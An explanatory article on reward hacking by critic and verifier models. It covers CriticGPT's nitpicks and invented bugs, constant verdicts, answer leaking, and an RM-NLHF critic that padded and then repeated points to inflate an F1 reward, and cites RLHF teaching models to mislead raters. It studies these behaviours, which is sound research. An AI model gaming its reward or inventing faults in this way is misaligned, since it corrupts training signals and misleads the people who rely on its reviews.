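# How critic models exploit the rewards that train them

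## What a critic model is and how it is rewarded

A critic model, or simply a critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer to it and writes a critique, a text describing the faults it finds in the answer. Many critiques end in a verdict: an overall judgement such as "correct", "incorrect" or a score out of ten. When the verdict is the main thing anyone wants from a critic, researchers tend to call it a verifier. The answer usually comes from another language model, the answering model, which may go on to revise its answer with the critique in hand. (Papers also call it the actor or the generator.)

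A critique can help a person judge an answer, and it can help a model judge or repair one. Developers increasingly train critics with a reward, a number that approximates the quality of each critique. Because the approximation is never perfect, critics have learned to score well by padding their critiques with complaints, inventing errors or giving every answer the same verdict. Which of these a critic learns depends heavily on what its reward measures.

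### Why people need the help

Developers train most chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and training on their approval can make that harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's output before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks and from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task, where a more general reward produced a smaller rise, from 40.8% to 48.2%. The training won more approval without reliably producing more correct answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without experiments, that optimising AI-written research to look correct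 to human judges tends to leave in the errors those judges miss.

People miss errors in ordinary use too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 Python users worked with a coding agent that on some tasks produced wrong code that still passed the available checks. Across 71 such tasks, participants found and fixed the defect in 28. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%, but these are small groups in a laboratory. In another condition, where the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem, participants readily spotted the faulty code. A critic can supply that kind of comment when no check fails.

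The volume of code adds to the difficulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) expect AI-written code to outgrow what people can review thoroughly. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, they report that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025.

Help from a model can also mislead people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. On items the model got wrong, unassisted panels of three were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison is observational, and the raters saw proposed answers, not critiques, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy people can lose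 when a trusted assistant is wrong.

### From imitation to reinforcement

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early attempt to train models for this job, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) paid labellers to summarise some aspect of a passage, describe flaws in summaries and mark whether other critiques were valid. They then trained language models to imitate the labellers on all three tasks. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

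OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) tested critics by asking labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more faults than those without help. Because they could have been accepting bad complaints, the team also had writers hide a deliberate flaw in some summaries. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% for the unassisted, so the extra complaints were generally valid. Most of the added faults were minor, though, and the task was easy compared with the harder evaluations critics are meant to help with, since the paper estimates that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

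These critics learned by imitating examples that somebody had to write. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the usual complaint that labelled critiques are expensive and hard to produce at scale. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score critiques, and later work moved to it, including CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Saunders and colleagues had found that larger models were better at criticising their own outputs, but they had already said that they did not know whether this encouraging trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

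On text, reinforcement learning runs as follows. The critic reads a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and writes a critique $c$ by drawing one word or word fragment after another from a probability distribution. Some procedure gives the finished critique a reward $r$. The training algorithm then adjusts the critic's parameters so that the choices behind a high-scoring critique become more probable. Over many rounds this pushes the critic, written $\pi$, towards the highest average reward:

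$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[\,r(x,y,c)\,\big]$$

Xi and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows as the critic moves away from the model it started as. Apart from that penalty, training uses only the reward $r$, so it does not favor a good critique over a bad one with the same $r$.

People cannot rate every critique that training produces, so developers often collect ratings for a sample of critiques and train a reward model to predict them. The predicted rating then serves as the reward. A critic trained this way can get higher rewards by exploiting both the raters' mistakes and the reward model's errors in predicting their ratings.

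Many recent critics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in DeepSeekMath. The critic writes a group of $N$ critiques of the same answer, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the advantage. Suppose four critiques receive rewards of 8, 5, 5 and 2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.1, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the critique that received 8 more likely and the one that received 2 less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that this helps critics, because every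 critique in the group has the same question, answer and answering model, so the difficulty of the case cancels out.

Critiques are compared only with others in their group. If they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, and the group provides no training signal. Suppose a verifier's reward depends only on its verdict, and it has come to call every answer wrong. Its critiques of any one answer all give the same verdict and earn the same reward, so the algorithm can't correct it.

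### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an answer contains $h$ real faults, the critic claims $a$ faults, and $M$ of those claims match real ones. Precision is the share of claims that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic claims. F1 combines them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M}{a}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M}{h}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

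If an answer has five faults and a critic makes four claims, three of them correct, the critic's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. If the critic then adds six guesses, one of which finds another fault, its recall rises to 0.8, but its precision falls to 0.4 and its F1 to 0.53. A reward based on recall alone would have increased with the guessing.

F1 discourages guessing less than it seems to. One more claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is about one in three for a critic at 0.67 and one in ten for a critic at 0.2, so weaker critics gain more from guessing. F1 is also useless when the answer has no flaws ($h = 0$), because it is zero if the critic makes any claims and undefined if it makes none. Whoever designs the reward has to decide separately what a critic should receive for making no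 claims.

How much precision a critic needs depends on who reads it. Trębacz and colleagues want each finding from their code reviewer to be worth the reader's time. If a finding has probability $p$ of being right, a right one saves $S$, checking it costs $V$ and a false alarm does damage $F$, then their measure of its value comes to

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Suppose fixing a bug saves an hour, checking the report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Reporting the bug saves time on average if the report has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A true but trivial complaint that saves three minutes isn't worth reporting even if it is certain, because checking it takes longer than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues accept lower recall in the reviewer that people use, but prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible when the check is used only to train a code-writing model.

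### Five things a critic can earn its reward for

Developers have rewarded critic models for critiques that a rater prefers to others, overlap with a human-written critique, reach a correct verdict, identify a confirmed bug, or lead to a successful revision of the answer. Each of these rewards fails to measure some part of a critique's quality.

Preference is the most widely usable signal because raters can compare critiques of almost anything. But it reflects the rater's impression of a critique. When a claim is too obscure to check, a false one looks much like a true one, and a fault the critique omits lowers its rating only if the rater knows about the fault. McAleese and colleagues expected both problems with their own contractors.

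Rewarding a critic for overlap with a human critique replaces the rater's impression with a fixed list of points. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to train models that judge pairs of answers, checks a critique point by point in this way. But if the critic finds a real fault that the human missed, it counts against the critic. Results from Saunders and colleagues suggest that unaided labellers miss many faults. Human critiques are also scarce. Of the 60,000 preference pairs in *EnGRICH*'s training data, 48,000 have no human critique and record only which answer was better.

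Where an answer key exists, the simplest reward is 1 if the critic's verdict agrees with the key and 0 otherwise, whatever reasons the critic gives. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "spurious correctness" for the share of right verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference judgement. They find that agreement in the reasons predicts how well a judging model trains other models, even after accounting for the accuracy of its verdicts. A verdict reward also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 80% of the answers in the training set are wrong, a critic that calls every answer wrong gets an average reward of 0.8.

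A confirmed bug is harder to fake. The critic has to supply evidence, such as an input on which the program fails, and running the program shows whether the bug is real. But the critic earns nothing for finding faults that no single input exposes, such as unreadable code. It also earns nothing for correctly judging a program sound, unless the designer adds a reward for that. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies how these rewards are balanced.

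A refinement reward scores the critic on whether the answering model's revised answer is correct. It can credit the critic for work the critic did not do, even though it sounds closest to the purpose of criticism. Kim and colleagues point out that a capable answering model can improve without using the critique, and that a valid critique can fail because the answering model cannot act on it. On writing tasks, they varied the size of the critic and the reviser separately. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated higher, but the revisions improved little on average. Revisions improved much more when larger models worked from the same critiques, so the reward partly measures the reviser's ability. The critic can also earn full reward by just stating the corrected answer, or by telling the answering model to leave a correct answer alone.

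### Reward hacking, and weaknesses that were there before

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's reward through a degenerate strategy, meaning behaviour that does not deliver what the reward was meant to measure. The model need not intend this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores above average.

The main ways critics exploit their rewards follow from the gaps above. Padding means adding generic, minor or repeated objections so that some of them count. These are usually nitpicks, which are true but unimportant complaints, or invented errors, which are faults the answer doesn't have. A critic gives a constant verdict when it judges nearly every answer the same way, whatever its quality. Under a refinement reward, the critic can advise the answering model to change nothing, or it can leak the answer by giving the corrected solution instead of describing the fault.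 Critics could plausibly also flatter the rater, or hedge so that no claim can be plainly wrong, but there is less evidence for these so far.

A trained critic that does one of these things may not have learned it from its reward, because language models find fault when asked to. Saunders and colleagues write that on the critique task they "force" their model to produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, and they used no reinforcement learning. McAleese and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when only prompted to criticise, produced more nitpicks and invented bugs than their trained critic, although the two models also had different amounts of training.

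Measuring a critic on the same answers before and after training shows whether a fault is a learned strategy or an older weakness. If the rate of invented errors is 30% both times, the reward failed to remove a weakness, whereas a rise from 10% to 30% means that training made the critic worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when models that judge answers were rewarded for the final judgement alone, their reasons agreed less with human reasons as training went on. The nearest measurements of hedging come from ordinary assistants. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that weasel words in answers to politically sensitive questions increased by around 9.8% after RLHF.

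Xi and colleagues tracked how accurately their critics judged answers during training, separately for answers that were originally right and originally wrong. When the reward came only from the answering model's revisions, accuracy rose on one kind of answer and fell on the other, a change that an average over both kinds can hide.

Even a clear change in behaviour after training does not show that the reward caused it, because the training process can bring out habits regardless of what it rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning models, controls for this by training one copy of the model on the same data for the same number of steps, but with random rewards. Wherever that copy changes as much as the properly trained one, the researchers withdraw their claim that the reward taught the behaviour. The same control would work for a critic. If padding grows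 just as fast under random rewards, rewriting the reward is unlikely to stop it.

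## CriticGPT: long lists of complaints and invented bugs under human ratings

OpenAI's CriticGPT, which critiques code, is an early example of a critic trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings. McAleese and colleagues documented both its successes and its faults. They started from a model in the GPT-4 family and recruited raters from the pool of contractors who also rated ChatGPT's answers. Each critique was a series of comments, and each comment began by quoting the code it criticized.

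One published sample mixes a good comment with poor ones. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly identified a security hole, since a folder with a similar name would pass this check. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write", though the task did not require writing. A third comment flagged the printed error message as a possible leak of sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the model overstated the severity of the other issues.

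### Inserted bugs and the rating form

A rater has to know what is wrong with a program to judge a critique of it. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They called this tampering. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the inserted bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

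The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code: three from models, and a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether it pointed out the inserted bug, which the paper calls critique-bug inclusion
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem, which measures comprehensiveness
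- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one fake problem, meaning an invented bug
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the other three

Contractors' guidance for the overall rating was to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoid nitpicks. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems record only whether a critique has any, so a critique with one invented bug can receive the same answer as one with six.

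When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques for overall quality, they often disagreed, especially on ordinary ChatGPT answers that someone had earlier rated poorly. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug and they could read its description, and they agreed most on whether a critique had mentioned that bug. This makes sense, because without a description each rater has to find the program's faults, decide which of the critic's claims are true and weigh the true ones against each other, and two raters can disagree at any of these steps. With a description, both can look for the same bug. The description doesn't help them check the critic's other claims, which can still be invented.

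Disagreement among raters also weakens the reward. If raters rank similar critiques in opposite orders, the reward model learns little about quality and may instead reward features raters tend to like, such as style. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified code, the critics did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspects that inconsistent ratings had produced a poorer reward model. The evidence for this is thinner than for the main results because GPT-4, rather than contractors, did the rating in that test.

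### What the reward measured

The reward model learned to predict the overall ranking. The answers about nitpicks and fake problems did not enter the reward separately, so an invented bug reduced the critic's reward only as much as it lowered a contractor's opinion of the whole critique, and only where the reward model predicted that effect. McAleese and colleagues then trained the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that limits how much each update can change the model.

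A critic could do well on part of this form by saying more. McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

Both can rise together even if the critic's individual claims get no better or worse. Suppose each claim independently has a chance $q$ of naming the inserted bug and a chance $s$ of being spurious, meaning a nitpick or an invented error. For a critique with $k$ claims,

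$$P(\text{bug caught}) = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one spurious claim}) = 1-(1-s)^k$$

With $q = 0.15$ and $s = 0.2$, a critique with two claims catches the bug 28% of the time and includes something spurious 36% of the time. A critique with six claims catches it 62% of the time and includes something spurious 74% of the time. A developer who looked only at bug inclusion would conclude that the critic that makes six claims is much better, although each of its claims is no more likely to be right.

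### The critic became more cautious

Reinforcement learning mostly pushed CriticGPT towards shorter lists of complaints, whereas another model learned to pad its critiques when its reward was overlap with human critiques. McAleese and colleagues report that the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone was more conservative than ChatGPT, with much higher precision and lower recall. This critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT prompted to criticise when the bugs were ones that contractors had previously detected in ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

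The reward may not explain all of the recall that CriticGPT lost relative to ChatGPT, because the production version of ChatGPT had received more data and compute. The team trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a duration and set-up closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that model on the detected bugs. So some of the lost recall probably came from CriticGPT having less training.

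The loss also depended on the kind of bug. On inserted bugs, which were like those in its training data, the critic missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching this result by enlarging the model alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. But they also found that the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters had a description of the inserted bug but had to find any other faults themselves, so the critic would often have lost little by leaving those out.

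Contractors' bias toward their own work may also have made the critic more cautious. They typically rated the gold critiques, which they had written themselves, higher than other people did, although they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful than their own. This biased the comparisons, because each gold critique competed directly with three model critiques. In the training data, the human critiques averaged about 126 tokens (words or word fragments), while the model critiques of the same answers averaged about 310. If the inflated ratings reached the reward model uncorrected, they would have favored short critiques about a single bug. McAleese and colleagues do not test whether this contributed to the critic's caution, but they avoided the bias in their evaluations by not having contractors rate their own critiques.

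### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to recover some of the lost comprehensiveness without retraining the critic. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), writes many critiques of the same answer and uses the reward model to choose among them. It works as follows:

1. Add the marker that opens a quotation to an empty critique, so that the critic has to quote a passage of the answer and comment on it. Generate four continuations.
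2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of the two, add the opening marker again and generate four continuations of each, which makes eight new candidates. Keep the best two of those.
4. Repeat until there have been four rounds in total.
5. Choose the final critique from all the candidates of all the rounds.

The first round produces four candidates and the other three produce eight each, which gives 28. The last step picks the candidate with the highest value of

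$$\text{score} = \text{reward-model score} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $m$ is a number called the length modifier. Here are two candidates under two values of $m$:

| Candidate | Reward-model score | Quoted passages | Total at $m = 0.1$ | Total at $m = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Longer | 0.9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The reward model prefers the shorter critique by 0.3. With a length modifier of 0.1, the two extra quotations in the longer critique add only 0.2, so the search also picks the shorter one. With a modifier of 0.2, they add 0.4, and the search picks the longer one. The two critiques tie at 0.15. McAleese and colleagues at one point call the modifier a "length penalty", which is confusing because the rule adds the term, so a positive value rewards length.

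The team tried four values of the modifier. With these, the critiques the search selected from the trained critic quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages. The version they call CriticGPT uses the setting that averages four. A higher modifier gave more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, so a developer could choose a balance after training. When the team ran the same search on ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting gave high precision. The search can only choose among the critiques a model writes, and the trained critic wrote better ones.

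The FSBS bonus counts quoted passages whether or not the comments on them are correct, and only the reward model's score counteracts it. Training a critic on the same formula would reward it for quoting passages with nothing wrong in them. FSBS keeps the critic's parameters fixed, so the bonus affects which critique is selected but can't train the critic to pad its critiques. A developer who sees too many nitpicks can lower the bonus. The search also forces every candidate to start with a quotation, which makes sense when the code is known to contain a bug but leaves no natural way to report that a program is fine.

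### How good the critiques were

On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Accounts of the work give both figures as "63%", so they are easy to confuse. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented bugs.

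The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They still made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the Python library a program used. But they also nitpicked and invented bugs far less often than either model. A preference rate can obscure this difference, because a contractor may rank a critique first for catching a serious bug while knowing that another of its claims is false.

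In another condition, contractors edited a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments, and less often added or reworded them. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those CriticGPT wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues found that no setting of FSBS matched this combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy. A contractor can delete a false claim and keep the rest of the critique, whereas the length modifier can only change which whole critique is selected.

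A critic is much less useful when its readers cannot tell which of its complaints are false. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. Such mistakes may also have inflated one of the paper's best-known results. The team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", and showed the critique to a contractor whenever it claimed a problem. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. Most of the answers were not code, so the critic was working outside its training. The result is good evidence that it could find faults raters had missed, but some of the gap could come from contractors believing false complaints,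 and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The critics also did not significantly help contractors identify correct code. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, with a critique of each but without being able to run the code. A test suite had already identified the correct solution, so accuracy could be measured directly, and a false complaint could not count as a success. The researchers used an early critic without FSBS. They suspect the critiques did not help because they had sampled many times to get a correct solution to each problem but had not given the critics comparable compute.

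McAleese and colleagues write that even after training, the "absolute rate" of nitpicks and invented bugs was "still quite high". They say they do not know the best balance between missed bugs and spurious claims. Finding it would have been too expensive, because they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model for each setting of the length modifier, then see which model wrote the best code.

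### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI had put precision ahead of recall for one use, code review that developers read. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches no problems. They consider CriticGPT an influence on their work, but designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

The reviewer differs from CriticGPT mostly in what it can look at. CriticGPT read a question and a short program. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), GPT-5-Codex moves through the whole codebase when it reviews a change, and runs code and tests to check it. Trębacz and colleagues compared this approach with GPT-5 given a default prompt and only the changed lines, which found many important problems but raised a lot of false alarms. Giving GPT-5 the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more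 critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training for review improved it further. CriticGPT's length modifier traded precision against recall, but better evidence improved both for the reviewer. None of these posts describes the reward used in that training, so they don't show whether the reviewer learned to exploit it.

Developers can still adjust how much the reviewer reports, now by instruction. In a talk on work with colleagues, Trębacz, who had proposed FSBS for CriticGPT, called this the most basic "knob" that a reviewer needs. Telling GPT-5 to list every possible issue in a change makes it list a great many, with lower precision. Telling it to report only serious bugs that a developer would certainly fix raises precision and lowers recall. OpenAI's default on GitHub, where many developers propose and review changes, is close to the second instruction. According to OpenAI's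 *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer flags only issues in the two highest priority classes, P0 and P1. A team that wants it to report typos in documentation has to add a rule that treats them as P1.

The reviewer can also say nothing. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the proposed changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people, and more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. These figures come from real use, and in one respect they are more informative than laboratory preferences, because an author who changes the code has done some work in response to the comment. But they also depend on what authors believe, and an author can accept a bad suggestion to save time or ignore a good one. They also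 leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed.

Even experienced reviewers find it hard to tell correct comments from invented ones. In the same talk, Trębacz said that the software engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate comments struggled when the code was not their own. Trębacz had also dismissed several comments on code Trębacz had written, and found only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Inserted bugs solved this problem for CriticGPT's raters by giving them a reference to compare comments with. A real repository has no such reference, and a rater who has a few minutes may mark a correct comment as invented.

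Trębacz and colleagues also advise against using one model both to review code for people and to score a code-writing model during training. The training check, for which they put recall first, can rely on extra information about the task, while the reviewer has to guess what the author intended. They add that a code-writing model trained too hard against an oversensitive check may become overly cautious or write in a stylised way to satisfy it, which would make its code worse to review. Their advice doesn't settle how to balance recall and precision in a critic that helps people rate training data, which McAleese and colleagues had left open.

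OpenAI went further towards confirmed findings in March 2026 with Codex Security, a tool that looks for security flaws. It first describes what the software does and where it is exposed, then searches for flaws and tests them in an isolated environment before reporting them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that false positives fell by more than 50% over repeated scans of the same repositories. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security To Find Hidden Code Vulnerabilities* adds that findings with exaggerated severity, a fault McAleese and colleagues had pointed out in CriticGPT's samples, fell by more than 90%. Both figures are OpenAI's own. A tool can cut its false positives just by reporting less, so the figures would mean more alongside the share of known flaws that it still found.

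OpenAI's more recent work on the ordinary reviewer was designed to test for both missed problems and false alarms. Teams can now write their own review rules into a file in the repository, such as a ban on renaming a message that other programs depend on. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, tested reviews on changes that broke such rules and on safe changes that resembled violations. With the rules, the reviewer found 98% of the required violations, compared with 58.3% for a baseline. The safe changes tested whether the reviewer leaves a clean change or a valid exception alone, which Srikanth calls restraint. Broad instructions could "easily create noise", while a few narrow rules that also described an acceptable alternative worked better. Srikanth gives no figure for restraint, so it isn't clear how many extra false alarms came with the higher detection rate.

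## A reward model that padded and repeated its critiques to match human ones

OpenAI's contractors rated each of CriticGPT's critiques as a whole. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a narrower reward, which a critic earns by making the same points as a person who judged the same answers. The critic first learned to make far too many points. After the researchers corrected that, it learned to keep repeating the same point.

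The critic is a generative reward model, meaning one that writes out its reasons. It reads a question and two answers, A and B, writes a critique comparing them, then picks one. Developers can use these picks as a reward when they train other models. The researchers call their training method RM-NLHF, after the paper's title.

### Right picks with poor reasons

Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the answer people preferred. This works well for maths problems with open-ended answers, because a model hardly ever guesses the right number. When it chooses between two answers, it guesses right half the time. If a model understands half the pairs it sees and guesses on the rest, it picks correctly 75% of the time, and a third of its correct picks are lucky. Training then reinforces the critiques behind the lucky picks as strongly as the sound ones.

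Correct picks came with flawed critiques 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for one model with 7 billion parameters. To judge each critique, the researchers had another language model list the points in it and in a human critique of the same pair, match the two lists and compute F1. They counted a critique as flawed if its F1 was 0.5 or lower. Points match only if they agree in substance and stance, so praise for the detail in answer A doesn't match praise for the detail in answer B.

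Some of the 26% for Gemini may be critiques of real faults that the human missed, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 44% for the small model.

Training on picks alone also affected the wording of critiques. On a validation set, a critic trained this way used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while one trained with RM-NLHF used 4,436. The first relied more on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", and the second on "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". The researchers conclude that rewarding only picks produces superficial, templated and nitpicky critiques. However, word counts can't show whether the more specific complaints are true.

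### Recall encouraged padding

The researchers wanted a second reward, which they call a process reward, for the critique itself. They first tried recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. The critic learned to write too many points. Its training reward rose and its benchmark performance fell, although the paper gives no figures for either.

A small example shows why. Suppose the human critique makes three points, and the critic can write either a focused critique or a padded one:

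| Critique | Points made | Human points matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Padded | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A reward for recall favors the padded critique, even though nine of its twelve points match nothing the human wrote. An extra point can raise recall but never lower it, so the reward never penalizes padding. Unlike CriticGPT's length modifier, this reward trained the critic itself to write more.

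F1 reverses the order of the two critiques, and the researchers switched to it.

### F1 did not stop repetition

The new reward worked at first, but after many more training steps the critic's responses became excessively long, its process reward rose unreasonably, and its reward for correct picks fell. The researchers found that the critic was repeating identical critiques.

They do not explain how repetition raised the score, since a correct F1 calculation gives nothing for saying something twice. One possible account is that the scoring model counted the copies. Take the focused critique above, with three points and two matches, and suppose the critic repeats one of the matching points nine more times. The result depends on how the scorer treats the copies:

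- If it merges them, the critique still has three points and two matches, and F1 stays at 0.67.
- If it counts each copy as a new claim but credits the match once, precision is 2 out of 12 and F1 falls to 0.27.
- If it counts each copy as a new claim and also as a match, precision is 11 out of 12, recall is still 0.67 and F1 rises to 0.77.

Only the third way of counting rewards repetition, and the published scoring prompt rules it out by requiring the scorer to count unique points and match each point only once. If the prompt already included those rules when the critic began repeating itself, the scorer (GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model) must have applied them badly to long, repetitive text.

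Another possibility is that the critic was exploiting a second scorer. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, about 22%, came with human critiques. For the other pairs, a model called MetaRM predicts the reward, having learned from critiques already scored by the first scorer. The researchers found that a MetaRM trained once and then frozen became steadily less accurate as the critic's writing changed, so they retrained it at every step. Even so, a critic drifting towards strange text could have changed faster than MetaRM adapted. The paper does not say which scorer gave the repetitive critiques high rewards.

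The fix was an instruction at the start of the scoring prompt to check for repetition before counting anything. If a critique makes the same point multiple times, it gets zero for precision, recall and F1. MetaRM learns from these scores, so it should also penalize repetition in pairs without human critiques.

The researchers don't report how well the check worked, and their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time to see what it contributes, don't include training without it. The final training run lasted 1,200 steps, compared with 150 in the preliminary experiments, and the resulting critic did well on benchmarks. That suggests repetition did not dominate again, but it reveals little about how often it still happened. The check is also crude. A critic that makes four good points and restates one in its conclusion could lose its whole process reward, while one that rewords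 a point each time might get past the check, which relies on a language model to notice that the sentences mean the same thing.

### No process reward for a wrong pick

The final reward combines the pick and the critique. For pairs with a human critique, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output breaks the required format} \\ 0 & \text{if the pick is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda P & \text{if the pick is right} \end{cases}$$

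where $P$ is 1 if the critique's F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the critique matters. For other pairs, MetaRM's prediction takes the place of $\lambda P$, limited to between 0 and $\lambda$.

A critic that picks the wrong answer gets no reward for its critique, however similar it is to the human one. The researchers call this outcome regularization. They adopted it because the similarity score is imperfect and made training unstable, while the answer people preferred gives a fixed label to check against. It also addresses the problem seen in the long training run, where process reward rose as the critic's picks got worse.

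Withholding the critic's process reward after a wrong pick improves benchmark accuracy less than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 0.648 for the full method and 0.628 without this rule. But the seven scores it lists for the full method average 0.634, so the gap is about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2. Two of the seven benchmarks improve slightly without the rule. The training curves are better evidence for the rule. The two versions start out alike, but the one without it stagnates or declines late in training.

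With the same correction, adding the process reward to a reward for picks raises the average from 0.616 to 0.634, not 0.648. This gain is more convincing than the other because all seven benchmarks improve.

Dropping the reward for picks had mixed effects. With MetaRM's prediction as the only reward, a critic built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.558, about the same as its 0.555 with the combined reward. The average for a critic built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.636 to 0.614, and its score on one benchmark fell from 0.520 to 0.356. The researchers also tried giving process reward only for pairs with human critiques and rewarding only the pick for the rest. This did worse than rewarding only the pick for every pair. They attribute the worse result to the conflict between the two rewards, which MetaRM removes by scoring both kinds of pair in a similar way.

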